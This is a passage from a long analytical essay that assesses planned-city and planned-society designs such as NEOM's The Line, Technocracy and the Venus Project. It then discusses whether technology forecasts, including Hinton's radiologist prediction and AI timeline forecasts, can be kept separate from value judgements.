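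The Saudi government has not officially cancelled any NEOM project. In April 2026, the governor of the state fund that owns NEOM confirmed that The Line was no longer a priority but denied that any project had been cancelled, according to *Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue* (2026), a Reuters report in Gulf Times. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that NEOM Stadium had been shelved indefinitely. *Ambicingiausias pasaulio miesto projektas pakibo ant plauko* (2026), in the Lithuanian newspaper Lrytas, reported that work would stop for at least four years. Hochwarth notes that NEOM's website now describes construction as "phased" and "demand-driven" and hardly mentions the original figures.

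The Line remains mainly an unbuilt design. This is partly because war with Iran has disrupted Saudi energy exports and the government expects a larger deficit. But the war does not explain the earlier cuts, which Il Post's *La città futuristica saudita “The Line” non sarà poi così grandiosa* attributed in March 2025 to badly underestimated costs and timescales. The forecasts of cost and construction time were therefore wrong, while the forecast of what life would be like in such a city remains untested.

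Parts of that second forecast did not need a test, because anyone could check them by arithmetic. NEOM promised that passengers would travel from one end to the other in 20 minutes. That requires an average of 510 kilometres an hour without stopping, and a train that doesn't stop is no use to people who live in the middle. In *Arguments for building The Circle and not The Line in Saudi Arabia* (2023), Rafael Prieto-Curiel and Dániel Kondor pointed out that a line is close to the worst possible shape for a city. If people are spread evenly along a line of length L, two of them chosen at random are on average this far apart:

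average distance = L / 3

Two residents of The Line would be about 57 kilometres apart on average. If the same 34 square kilometres formed a circle, its radius would be only 3.3 kilometres and the average distance would fall to about 3 kilometres, so most residents could walk or cycle to see each other. The designers wanted a compact city without cars, but building it as a line makes that harder, however much money is available.

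The city does not yet have residents who could reject its values. Members of the Huwaitat tribe already lived on the site, and some refused to leave. Security forces killed one of them, Abdul Rahim al-Huwaiti, in April 2020 after he posted videos protesting against the evictions. The authorities said he opened fire first. Popper's warning that the rulers behind such schemes tend to silence complaints applies here, and those rulers may also stop hearing complaints about costs.

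### What a few cases can show

Few planned cities exist, and they differ in climate, government and budget. Suppose that 30 per cent of cities built on some design would succeed. Three attempts would still all fail about a third of the time, so three failures would be weak evidence that the design never works. An explanation of why they failed can add to this evidence, especially if someone proposed it before the outcome was known. For example, economists' reasons for expecting skilled people to leave an equal-sharing community, such as a kibbutz, would apply far beyond Israel.

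A single city also has no control group. The kibbutzim allow better comparisons because there were more than 250 of them, with similar rules, and the debt crisis affected them unequally. Researchers can therefore say more about what undermined equality in the kibbutzim than about how the superquadras affected class divisions.

The aims may change as well. Brasília succeeded in moving the government inland but failed to house all classes together, so the verdict depends on which aim the judge picks. The Line's backers have changed their aims during construction. Arab News' *Public Investment Fund* (2026) describes a new strategy that gives more weight to financial returns, and a commentary in the same newspaper, *From Neom to wartime logistics, Saudi Arabia has learned to pivot* (2026), praises the kingdom for not treating the original blueprint as "sacrosanct". Abandoning a bad plan is sensible,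 but if backers count both completing the city and abandoning it as successes, no outcome can count against their judgement. A resolution rule written at the start would prevent this.

A commune's success is usually weaker evidence about a whole society than its failure, because the people who join tend to believe in it. If equal sharing breaks down among volunteers, it will probably break down sooner among people who never wanted it. There are exceptions, since a commune may also attract people who expect to live off the others, and a state can tax people who would leave a commune. Designs that nobody has built, such as the circular cities of the Venus Project, have not been tested even on volunteers. The kibbutzim had prestige and public support but never attracted most Israelis. In 1952, only about one in twenty of the country's Jewish population lived on them.

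## Can a forecast of technology tell us how society should be organised?

Built societies offer so little evidence that many authors support their designs with a forecast of technology instead. The reasoning usually goes like this:

1. Technology T will arrive.
2. Once it does, the present order will fail, or arrangement A will work best.
3. So we should adopt A.

Suppose a writer predicts that robot taxis will replace private cars by 2045, and concludes that cities should own the taxis and run them as a public service. Even if the prediction is correct, the conclusion needs three more premises. The first is that the taxis will have the effects the writer describes, such as emptying car parks, though they might instead fill the roads while looking for passengers. The second is that no other arrangement, such as private fleets that pay a road toll, would work as well. The third is that the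 result is desirable, which no fact about taxis can establish.

Authors often argue at length for line 1, the technology forecast, and hardly at all for the rest. Yet line 1 may be the safest part, since Wise found that Americans had predicted technologies better than their effects. The probabilities also multiply, so someone who is 80 per cent sure of the forecast about taxis, 60 per cent sure that they would then have the expected effects, and 50 per cent sure that public ownership would then work best should be only 24 per cent sure of all three.

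A forecast that the present order will fail gives even less support to any particular design for its replacement. If a town's only coal mine will close in five years, the town has to change, but the closure is not a reason to build a casino rather than a turbine factory.

### Marx and Engels

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels went further than most and used a forecast in place of a design. Earlier socialists had described their ideal societies in detail. Leopold's *On Marxian Utopophobia* mentions Charles Fourier's hour-by-hour work schedules, Robert Owen's divorce procedures with cooling-off periods, and Henri de Saint-Simon's rules for a council in charge of the naval budget. Engels argued in *Socialism Utopian and Scientific* (1880) that the more detail these writers added, the more they drifted into "pure phantasies". He thought socialists should look for solutions in "the stubborn facts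 of the existing system of production".

Engels argued that machines had made production the joint work of many people, but the owners still kept the product. Competition, he said, forced each owner to install better machines, which put people out of work and produced more goods than the public could afford. He counted a crisis about every ten years since 1825 and believed that the sixth was under way in 1877. He took the merging of firms into trusts, such as the 48 British alkali works that combined in 1890, as evidence that a whole industry could follow a single plan. He predicted that the workers would eventually seize power, take over the factories and plan production for everyone. The state would then die out because there would be no class left for it to hold down.

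Neither Marx nor Engels would describe the new society in much detail. In the afterword to the second German edition of *Capital* (1873), Marx mocked a French journal for complaining that he analysed facts instead of writing recipes "for the cook-shops of the future". Leopold finds three reasons for this in their writings: a blueprint would take decisions away from the people who had to live by it, its authors could not know what circumstances those people would face, and nobody needed one because the new society was already growing inside the old. They compared the workers to midwives, who deliver a baby without designing it.

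Leopold rejects all three arguments. Publishing a plan doesn't force anyone to follow it, just as a guidebook doesn't force tourists to go up the Eiffel Tower. Plans can also be useful without being accurate, since people plan their next fifteen years without foreseeing every illness or job offer. The midwife argument fails because Marx and Engels never explained what process within capitalism would produce socialist institutions that worked.

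That omission is serious because it affects the burden of proof. Someone who proposes a design should give readers some evidence that it would work. Marx and Engels needed evidence that history would produce a society that worked, which is at least as hard to show. But their burden looked lighter because they could dismiss any request for details as unscientific.

Marx and Engels were also inconsistent about how much anyone can foresee. In 1881 Marx told a Dutch socialist that nobody could say in advance what a socialist government should do on taking power, since that would depend on the circumstances. Yet Engels was confident that the state would die out. People who have seen similar cases can sometimes foresee an outcome without the details, as a doctor can expect a patient to recover without knowing which day the fever will break. Engels had no similar case to rely on, because nobody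 had seen an industrial economy run without markets or a state.

Engels thought the workers' victory would need at least England, France and Germany, but no lasting workers' revolution took place in England or France. He also expected the state to die out after taking over industry. In the Soviet Union it took over nearly all industry and showed no sign of dying out. A Marxist can reply that Russia was too poor in 1917 to be a fair test. That is a reasonable defence of the forecast about the state, but it does not explain the lack of a lasting revolution in England or France.

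Marx once sketched part of a design for society, in *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875). In the first phase of communism, each worker would receive a certificate for the hours worked, less a deduction for common funds such as schools, and could exchange it for goods that had taken the same amount of labour to make. Marx himself criticised this arrangement because a worker with several children would earn no more than a childless colleague who did the same work. He expected a later and richer society to distribute goods by need instead. The sketch is only a few paragraphs long, but it is specific enough for readers to find problems in it, which is a good reason to write more such sketches.

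In a companion chapter, *Marx, Engels, and Some (Non-Foundational) Arguments against Utopian Socialism*, Leopold suggests that some of the disasters of the twentieth century may partly reflect this neglect of design, though he doesn't defend the suggestion there. He also cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who warned that without recipes "there's no reason to think we'll get food we like". Popper, quoted in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, had similarly complained that Marx's socialism did not teach "the ways and means of constructing socialist institutions". The historical claim is hard to test, because Soviet rulers might have followed a bad plan just as ruthlessly. But a detailed plan would at least have let economists raise the problem of prices before the revolution, rather than three years after it, when Mises published his objection.

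### Technocracy

The American Technocracy movement also claimed to derive a new society from facts about machines, but it was willing to describe that society. Its leader, Howard Scott, ran an "Energy Survey of North America" from Columbia University. Time's *Science* column reported that the movement thought it could calculate all of society's wealth in units of energy. According to LittleSis' *Energy Survey of North America*, Scott told the American Statistical Association in June 1932 that industrial employment had peaked in 1919 while output kept growing.

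The Technocrats concluded from such figures that machines were permanently replacing workers. They argued that people without wages could not buy what the machines made, so an economy based on wages and prices would break down. The Technocrats Magazine (1933), which popularised the theory, warned of unemployment "doubling and tripling", a revolt of the unemployed, and half the population losing their homes.

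Their remedy, as Time described it, was to have the country's 300,000 engineers and technical experts run it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Technocracy Movement*, they would price each product by the energy used to make it and replace money with "energy certificates". These resemble Marx's labour certificates, but count energy instead of hours worked. Scott also promised every citizen an income of $20,000 a year for a minimum amount of work.

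The figure for 1919 was roughly right but misleading. American factories had about as many workers in 1929 as in 1919 and produced far more, but shops, offices and garages had taken on millions of people in the meantime. Factory employment later rose well above its 1919 level during the Second World War and did not peak until 1979. Unemployment was at least 25 per cent in the winter of 1932–33, but it fell to about 14 per cent by 1937 and below 2 per cent during the war, even though machines kept improving. Lack of demand must therefore have caused most of the unemployment.

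In 1929, before the Depression, American output came to about $850 per person, so paying everyone the promised $20,000 would have required about 23 times as much output. Even one such income per household would have required about six times as much. Scott may have believed that engineers could raise output that far by removing waste, but output had grown by only a few per cent a year in the 1920s, and professional economists were scornful.

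Energy is also a poor measure of value. A labourer's muscles deliver only about half a kilowatt-hour in an eight-hour day, so by this measure a day's digging is worth about as much as running an electric heater for half an hour. Because energy is only one of many scarce resources, planners who economise on it alone may waste land, copper or skilled labour. Energy therefore cannot replace market prices in the role Mises described.

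American Heritage estimates that Technocracy clubs had up to 250,000 members in early 1933. On 13 January Scott gave a speech at New York's Hotel Pierre to 400 guests and a national radio audience, and it went badly. Colleagues at Columbia broke with him later that month. Temple (1944), a hostile Marxist critic, recalled that the craze faded in 1933 as the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme of reforms, replaced it in the headlines. Scott sought attention again in 1942, but Technocracy never regained its following.

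The New Deal damaged the Technocrats' argument much more than a bad speech could, because it was an alternative they had left out. IEET's *1930s Post-Scarcity Dreams* describes how they presented an economy run by technicians as the only way to prevent collapse. Roosevelt's government instead kept prices and wages, insured bank deposits, paid people to build roads and schools, and introduced unemployment insurance. Economists still argue about how much each measure helped, and the war contributed a great deal to the recovery. But the United States recovered without abolishing money, so Scott was wrong that this was necessary.

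### The Venus Project

The American designer Jacque Fresco argued that automation could make money unnecessary. He and Roxanne Meadows ran the Venus Project from a site in Florida, where they built models of circular cities. Their book *Designing the Future* (Fresco, 2007) includes a chapter on using the scientific method, which Fresco wanted to apply to society as a whole.

In Fresco's "resource-based economy", the Earth's resources belong to everyone, and people receive goods and services without money, barter or debt. Automated factories do most of the work. Sensors in fields, warehouses and power stations send data to computers, which adjust production to match what people use and what the environment can supply. Fresco thought that this would produce enough for everyone, and that most crime and war would disappear along with scarcity.

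The critical article *The Venus Project* quotes the organisation's answer to the question of who would be in charge: "No one does." Decisions would follow from new technology and measurements of what the Earth can provide. The organisation's *Jacque Fresco*, a post introducing one of its videos, calls "Who makes the decisions?" the old question and argues that the real one is how people arrive at decisions. *A Global Holistic solution*, a student's page that presents the project's case, adds that most problems are now technical and need "methodologies rather than personal opinions".

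When people agree on a goal, measurement can settle a lot of what politicians argue about. Nearly everyone wants drinking water without lead, for example, so engineers don't need a vote to decide whether a pipe is poisoning people.

But engineers can't find the goal by measuring, and Fresco chose one himself. In a talk that VoiceTube transcribed, he said that designers would make products last as long as possible, because the major concern would be human well-being instead of profit. Many people would agree, but this is still a value, and it leaves a lot undecided. A refrigerator built to last fifty years takes more steel, and it leaves a family with an old, inefficient model for decades. Engineers can measure the steel, the electricity and the hours of repair, but not how much steel it is worth using to save an hour of repair. Somebody has to give the computer these weights, just as somebody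 has to rank the outputs when a planner uses linear programming, and that person is making the decisions.

The critical article describes the whole scheme as central planning with computers. Yates, in a thesis on Fresco's ideas about crime, discusses the related dangers that the project might sacrifice subcultures for the greater good and create a new power elite. Saying that no one decides makes these dangers worse, because it leaves people who object to a decision with nobody to vote out.

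Fresco's best reply is that abundance would remove the need for such choices. If there is plenty of steel, nobody has to weigh it against repairs. But for this to work, automation would have to end the scarcity of nearly everything people want, which is a much stronger forecast than cheap refrigerators. Suppose a million people want to live beside a lake that has room for ten thousand. Factories cannot make more of that shore. The homes could be allocated by lottery, queue, need or price, and there is no scientific basis for choosing among these methods.

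### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. The New Republic quotes him adding that it might take ten, "but we've got plenty of radiologists already". The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage disagreed. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his prescription.

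This advice concerned one profession rather than a whole society, but it has the same structure, and there is far better evidence of how it turned out. Hospitals did adopt the technology. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29 per cent more cancers than standard screening and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

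Yet demand for radiologists grew. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic had 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016. It also reports an American College of Radiology forecast that the supply of radiologists would grow by 26 per cent over the next thirty years. The Mayo Clinic is a rich hospital and not typical, but the average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which is hard to explain if hospitals had more radiologists than they needed.

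This is partly because radiologists do more than read scans. They also advise other doctors, decide which scan a patient needs and carry out procedures. When reading a scan costs less, hospitals can also end up ordering more of them. Suppose reading takes half of a radiologist's time and AI cuts that part by 60 per cent. The work per scan falls by 30 per cent, so if hospitals order about 43 per cent more scans, they need as many radiologists as before.

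In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, as AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected radiologists and AI to interpret most images together.

Being right about the direction partly defends Hinton's forecast, but not his advice to stop training radiologists immediately. An American who began medical school in 2016 would have qualified as a radiologist in about 2025. If every student had followed Hinton's advice, hospitals would have had no new radiologists from that group just as they were competing to hire more. Some students may have done so. A doctor in training wrote in The New Republic that at least a few acquaintances had chosen other careers because of such predictions. Hinton's outer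 limit of ten years ran out in late 2026. Even if AI makes most radiologists unnecessary in the 2030s, patients needed them in the meantime.

The advice also depended on an unstated comparison of two mistakes. Let p be the probability that a newly trained radiologist will not be needed, W the waste of training one who isn't, and S the harm of lacking one who is. Stopping makes sense only if:

p > S / (S + W)

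If lacking a radiologist does four times as much harm as training one too many, p, the chance that hospitals won't need the person, has to be above 80 per cent. Someone who finds an outcome "completely obvious" may well give it a probability that high, but Hinton was confident about how well machines would read images.

### When "can" becomes "ought"

In *The Triumph of Technology* (1967), the planner Hasan Ozbekhan complained that people had begun to treat something being technologically possible as a reason for doing it, which is the general habit behind such arguments. The subtitle, "'can' implies 'ought'", reverses a principle associated with Immanuel Kant, that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Ozbekhan made his case in terms of *normative planning*, in which planners decide what is worth achieving before they choose the means.

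Being able to do something doesn't always mean that one ought to do it. If a government has only enough money for a dam or a hospital, it could build either one, but it can't have a duty to build both. New abilities do sometimes bring new obligations, though. Once a vaccine exists, a government can no longer excuse children's deaths from the disease by saying that it had no way to prevent them. The government already had a duty to protect the children, and with the vaccine it could do so.

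Forecasts can legitimately affect a design by ruling out some options and changing the drawbacks of others. A pension scheme that needs four workers for every pensioner is not a serious option for a country that will soon have two. A forecast of cheap robot taxis makes a ban on private cars easier to defend, because the taxis could carry disabled residents and night workers who would otherwise be stranded, but it does not show that a city should impose the ban.

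Suppose a councillor judges that a ban would be worth 30 points to the city if the taxis arrive and would cost it 20 points if they don't. With p as the chance that they arrive, the ban is worth adopting if:

30p − 20(1 − p) > 0

This holds when p is above 40 per cent. A colleague who cares more about leaving people with no way home would need a higher p, but both might agree to build the tram lines now and decide on the ban once they know whether the taxis have arrived.

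## Can one forecast that a technology will arrive without judging whether it should?

A councillor deciding on a car ban needs to know how likely robot taxis are, and would prefer an estimate that isn't affected by the forecaster's opinion of them. The *value-free ideal* is the view that moral and political values should not influence decisions about what the evidence shows. The German sociologist Max Weber defended it in essays from 1904 to 1917, published in English as *The Methodology of the Social Sciences* (1949). Weber thought that scholars' values rightly decide which questions they ask, but he wanted scholars to keep statements of fact apart from statements of preference, so that an audience could accept one without the other.

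Weber also wanted to protect values from science. He complained that economists had been slow to distinguish what is from what should be, partly because many believed that a law of evolution governed economic life and that whatever was "inevitably emergent" was therefore right. His counterexample was a syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist. Even if a sociologist proved that the revolution would fail, this would not show that the syndicalist should give up, because some people care more about staying true to a conviction than about winning.

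People forecast things they dread, which is the simplest argument that forecasts and values can be separated. An oncologist who tells a patient that the cancer will probably return does not want it to. People with opposite wishes can also agree on a forecast. A taxi driver and an investor in robot taxis could study the same trials and both put the chance of driverless taxis by 2045 at 70 per cent.

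One can therefore, at least sometimes, forecast that a technology will arrive without judging whether it should. Critics reply that values still influence forecasting in several ways. Some of these affect a forecast's truth or accuracy, while others affect only which forecasts people make and how they use them.

### Choosing the question and the words

People choose what to forecast based on what they think matters. A city might commission a study of how many hours robot taxis will save commuters, but not of how many drivers will lose their jobs. The philosopher Richard Rudner attacked the ideal of value-free science in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), but he thought this argument against it "too frail". Defenders of the ideal can reply that choosing a problem comes before the research and isn't part of solving it. The city's reasons for wanting an estimate of hours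 saved don't make the estimate any less accurate.

That reply works for a single forecast but not for a collection of them. A council that reads ten accurate reports about time savings and none about drivers will probably get a misleading picture of what robot taxis would do. The remedy is to let people with other concerns commission forecasts too.

Loaded words can be a bigger problem because they can affect whether a forecast counts as having come true. Weber examined the word "progress", which can mean moving further along a scale, finding a more efficient way to do something, or making life better. When researchers write about progress in AI, they usually mean that scores have risen, but a reader may think they mean that things are improving. If someone predicts "great progress in transport by 2045", people who enjoy driving and people who hate it could watch the same events and disagree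 about whether the prediction came true. They would disagree much less if the forecast were that half of all urban car journeys will have no human driver.

Some value-laden words are hard to avoid in forecasts. Before anyone can forecast when "safe" driverless taxis will arrive, someone has to choose how many deaths are acceptable. The date might be 2032 if the taxis can cause as many deaths as human drivers do, and 2040 if they can cause only a tenth as many. Evidence about the taxis can't show which standard is right. But once someone has chosen a standard, the date is a factual question, and a forecaster who doesn't want to choose can give a date for each.

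### Inductive risk

Rudner's own argument was that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that it is probable enough. He thought the amount of evidence required should depend on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure Manhattan Project scientists had been, before they tested the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked how sure they needed to be.

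The risk of harm from wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a claim is now known as *inductive risk*, a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel. It matters whenever a forecaster has to choose between issuing a warning and keeping quiet. Let p be the probability of a flood, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the extra harm if the flood comes without a warning. The expected cost of warning people is (1 − p)F, and the expected cost of silence is pM. A warning is worthwhile if:

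pM > (1 − p)F, which means p > F / (F + M)

If a missed warning does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the forecaster should warn people whenever the chance of a flood is above 10 per cent. The forecaster would be right to issue these warnings even if most of them turned out to be false alarms. If a false alarm did nine times as much harm as a missed warning, the threshold would be 90 per cent.

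The same kind of threshold applies to Hinton's advice about radiologists and to a ministry considering whether to warn taxi drivers that their jobs will disappear within ten years. A false alarm would make some drivers retrain for nothing, while silence might leave others unprepared. Two officials who agree on the probability could still disagree about whether to issue the warning, as the councillors did about the car ban.

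### Would it be enough to report a probability?

The forecaster could avoid this decision by giving the town the probability and letting the town decide. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists should do this. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The statement "this batch is safe" doesn't specify whether a doctor will give it to children or a vet will give it to pet monkeys.

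Suppose the batch is 99 per cent likely to be safe. If infecting a child is 1,000 times as bad as wasting a good dose, the doctor should use the batch only if the probability that it is safe is above 99.9 per cent. If infecting a monkey is only ten times as bad, the vet's threshold is about 91 per cent. The doctor should therefore reject the batch and the vet should use it. A scientist who calls it "safe" or "unsafe" will mislead one of them, but the 99 per cent figure is useful to both.

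Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He seems right on this point, because someone can be 70 per cent confident of rain without accepting a further claim about their own confidence. But Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties, which "may be fatal", including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability.

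The philosopher Heather Douglas (2000) gave a better answer to Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She pointed out that researchers make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the study's slides of female rats' livers. Pathologists re-examined the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and the tumour counts differed each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify some slides, so they voted. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 count.

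A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless tends to make dioxin look safer than it is, which puts the public at risk, while one who calls them all cancerous may impose needless costs on industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this, because livers from the rats on higher doses showed obvious signs of poisoning. Douglas concluded that the pathologists had to consider the consequences of each kind of mistake.

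The researchers also had to decide whether the study had found a safe dose. The 50 rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than rats that received none. But if that dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, a group of only 50 would have about a 60 per cent chance of showing no extra case. Someone who treats the lack of a detectable effect as proof of safety is taking a risk with public health, and a policymaker who sees only the final estimate may never learn that this risk was taken.

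Technology forecasters make similar choices. Some taxis drive themselves but need help from a remote human in situations their software can't handle. If a forecaster counts them as driverless, the trend will be further along and the predicted date will probably be earlier.

Douglas shows that someone has to deal with the borderline cases, but not that the consequences of error should decide them. A pathologist could record that a growth is 60 per cent likely to be cancerous, and count ten such growths as six expected cancers. A forecaster could publish two dates, one including the remotely assisted taxis and one excluding them. Either method leaves the value judgement to whoever uses the forecast.

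Another good reason not to adjust a probability for the consequences of error is that the user may adjust for them again. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a flood is 6 per cent but reports 12 per cent to be safe. A town that evacuates at 10 per cent will do so, although by its own standard it should have stayed put. The town already took into account that a missed flood is worse than a false alarm when it chose its threshold, so the forecaster's adjustment counts this a second time.

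Nobody can report every choice in this way, though, because a study may involve hundreds of them, and checking them takes time and money. Douglas cites a cost of roughly $3 million for a two-year cancer study with 200 rats. It is therefore reasonable for researchers to check most carefully where a mistake would do the most harm.

Forecasters may also have to fit their beliefs into a form that other people have chosen. *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (Steele, 2012) revives Rudner's conclusion, partly by generalising his assumption about how scientists must communicate their results. A flood agency, for example, might be able to issue only a green, amber or red alert. If amber means a 10 to 50 per cent chance of flooding and the forecaster's estimate is around 10, the forecaster has to choose between green and amber, and the consequences of error are a sensible basis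 for choosing. This is a good objection to the claim that expert advice can be completely free of values, but it is less of a problem for a forecaster who can publish the estimate itself.

Even Douglas keeps an important part of the value-free ideal. She distinguishes an *indirect* role for values, in deciding which risks of error to accept, from a *direct* role, in which values are themselves reasons for a choice. A direct role is proper when someone chooses a topic or refuses to experiment on people without their consent, but not when someone decides what the evidence shows. Wanting robot taxis to arrive is not evidence that they will, just as wanting dioxin to be harmless is not evidence that it is.

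### Forecasting what other people want

Whether a technology arrives depends partly on what people decide, and they often decide on moral grounds. A forecaster therefore has to take account of values, but these can be other people's. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that a government will adopt a permissive policy on robot taxis, and that they would then have a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2045. There is a 30 per cent chance of a restrictive policy, under which the chance of arrival is only 20 per cent. The overall forecast is:

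P(arrival) = (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69

The 70 per cent figure rests on estimates of what voters, ministers and judges will want and how much power each will have. A forecaster might base these on opinion polls, campaign donations and the fate of earlier transport laws. If many voters believe that machines should never be able to kill a pedestrian, that belief lowers the chance of a permissive policy whether or not the forecaster shares it. Similarly, a pollster can predict that a party they dislike will win.

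A forecaster's own values can still distort this estimate. Someone who finds the case for a ban overwhelming may assume that other people will come to agree. A forecaster can check this assumption by looking for signs that opinion is shifting that way, such as changes in the polls.

The overall figure of 69 per cent is useful to a car-park owner, who can't choose the policy. The government can choose it, so it needs the two conditional forecasts instead, 90 and 20 per cent, which show how much its decision matters. Quoting only the 69 per cent makes the taxis look like something that will simply happen to the country. Calling them inevitable means claiming that both conditional forecasts are close to 100 per cent. The overall figure would also change with politics. If the chance of a permissive policy fell to 40 per cent, the forecast would drop to 48 per cent without any change in the technology.

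However, when forecasters help to decide the outcome, their view of whether a technology should arrive can be evidence about whether it will. In *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, a review of psychological experiments, Krizan and Windschitl (2007) note that the usual rule against letting desires affect expectations doesn't apply to people who have some control over the outcome. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, and so can reasonably expect a better result. Similarly, a transport minister who is determined to allow robot taxis should put the chance of a permissive policy well above 70 per cent.

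But it is evidence only because the minister can act on it, and an outside forecaster who opposes the taxis could use the same evidence. Nor does the minister's enthusiasm justify raising the 90 per cent, except so far as the minister can do something about the remaining obstacles, such as by paying for better roads. (Publishing a forecast may also influence what other people do, which is a separate complication.)

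### Wishful thinking

Wishful thinking makes forecasts less accurate, but however common it is, it doesn't show that forecasting a technology is inseparable in principle from judging whether it should arrive. People can call wishful thinking a mistake only because they distinguish what someone wants from what that person should expect.

In the 1932 US presidential election, 93 per cent of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, as did 73 per cent of Herbert Hoover's supporters for their own candidate. Wishful thinking may explain these figures, but Krizan and Windschitl point out other possible causes. Voters who had heard mostly good things about a candidate might both prefer him and rate his chances highly, and some people may have supported Roosevelt because they expected him to win. Krizan and Windschitl therefore reviewed only experiments in which researchers varied how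 desirable an outcome was. They use *desirability bias* to mean any effect that wanting an outcome has on how strongly a person expects it.

Most of the experiments were games of chance. In a typical one, participants knew what share of the cards in a pack were marked and predicted whether they would draw a marked one. Drawing a marked card sometimes won them money and sometimes lost it. When participants had to make a yes-or-no prediction, their odds of predicting an outcome were about 2.3 times as high if they wanted it. For example, if 40 per cent of people predicted a marked card when it would lose them money, about 60 per cent would predict one when it would win them money. But when researchers asked for a probability or a level of confidence instead, the average effect was almost exactly zero.

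One likely reason is that participants could work out the probability from the pack. If half the cards are marked, the chance of drawing a marked one is obviously 50 per cent. Predicting yes is then as reasonable as predicting no, so people may as well choose the pleasant answer. This is some support for asking forecasters for probabilities, but they can't calculate the chance of robot taxis as participants could calculate the chance of a marked card.

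The experiments on more realistic events are therefore more relevant, but they are few and inconsistent. Across the five that Krizan and Windschitl could combine, desirability raised people's probability estimates by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect. In two of them, researchers put people on arbitrary teams for a darts contest, and the members of each team rated its chances somewhat higher than their opponents did. In another, people were too optimistic about their teammate's chances in easy trivia categories and too pessimistic in hard ones. In a further experiment that Krizan and Windschitl could not include in the average, researchers offered people a lottery ticket if the stock market moved by a certain amount, and found no effect.

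Later experiments found stronger evidence of the bias. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) collected predictions from American football fans throughout a season, and the fans stayed too optimistic about their favourite teams despite months of results. *Not by desire alone*, a later article, reports that researchers have also found the bias when they randomly assigned which outcome people would want, and when they offered up to $50 for accurate predictions.

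Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their wishful thinking when they know someone will check their predictions. If so, wishful thinking could be worse in forecasts about technology several decades away, since the forecaster may have retired or died before anyone can check. None of these experiments tested such forecasts.

Forecasts of AI offer a rough test. According to the "Maes-Garreau law", people tend to predict that a life-saving technology will arrive just before they would otherwise die. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for this pattern in 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Twelve of the predicted dates (22 per cent) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the 60 years around the expected death, about 17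 per cent would have done so, so there is little sign of the pattern.

*The Maes-Garreau Law*, a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reports another check on a later version of the data. There was almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the number of years until the predicted date. If people tended to predict that AI would arrive at the end of their own lives, older people would expect it much sooner than younger people.

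This is good evidence against one kind of wishful thinking, but people may want AI to come soon for other reasons, such as money or fame. The original claim was also about uploading a human mind to a computer, which would save someone from death more directly than human-level AI would. The data behind that claim no longer exist. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who think AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. That would be a better test, but a positive result, like the Roosevelt figures, could have explanations other than wishful thinking. For example, people impressed by current AI systems may both like the technology and expect it to improve quickly.

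Armstrong and Sotala did find a slight excess of predictions 16 to 25 years ahead, with 21 of 62 "expert" predictions in that range. Such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but distant enough that being wrong may not harm their career. Armstrong and Sotala called this weak evidence, and it may be weaker than they thought. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* argues that they probably mistook a label for predictions based on expert intuition for one marking predictions made by experts.

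### Sociotechnical imaginaries

The strongest case against separating forecasts of a technology from judgments about it comes from scholars who study how societies imagine technology. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim wrote about *sociotechnical imaginaries* in a 2009 comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Their 2015 book, *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, defines these as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to make possible. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) calls such visions "normative rather than merely predictive".

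The argument against separation goes roughly like this:

1. Major technologies arrive because governments and companies pay for them.
2. They pay because they share a vision of a good future that includes the technology.
3. Public forecasts by powerful institutions help to create and spread that vision, and make other futures harder to imagine.
4. So when a powerful institution forecasts a technology, it is also promoting a view of how people should live.

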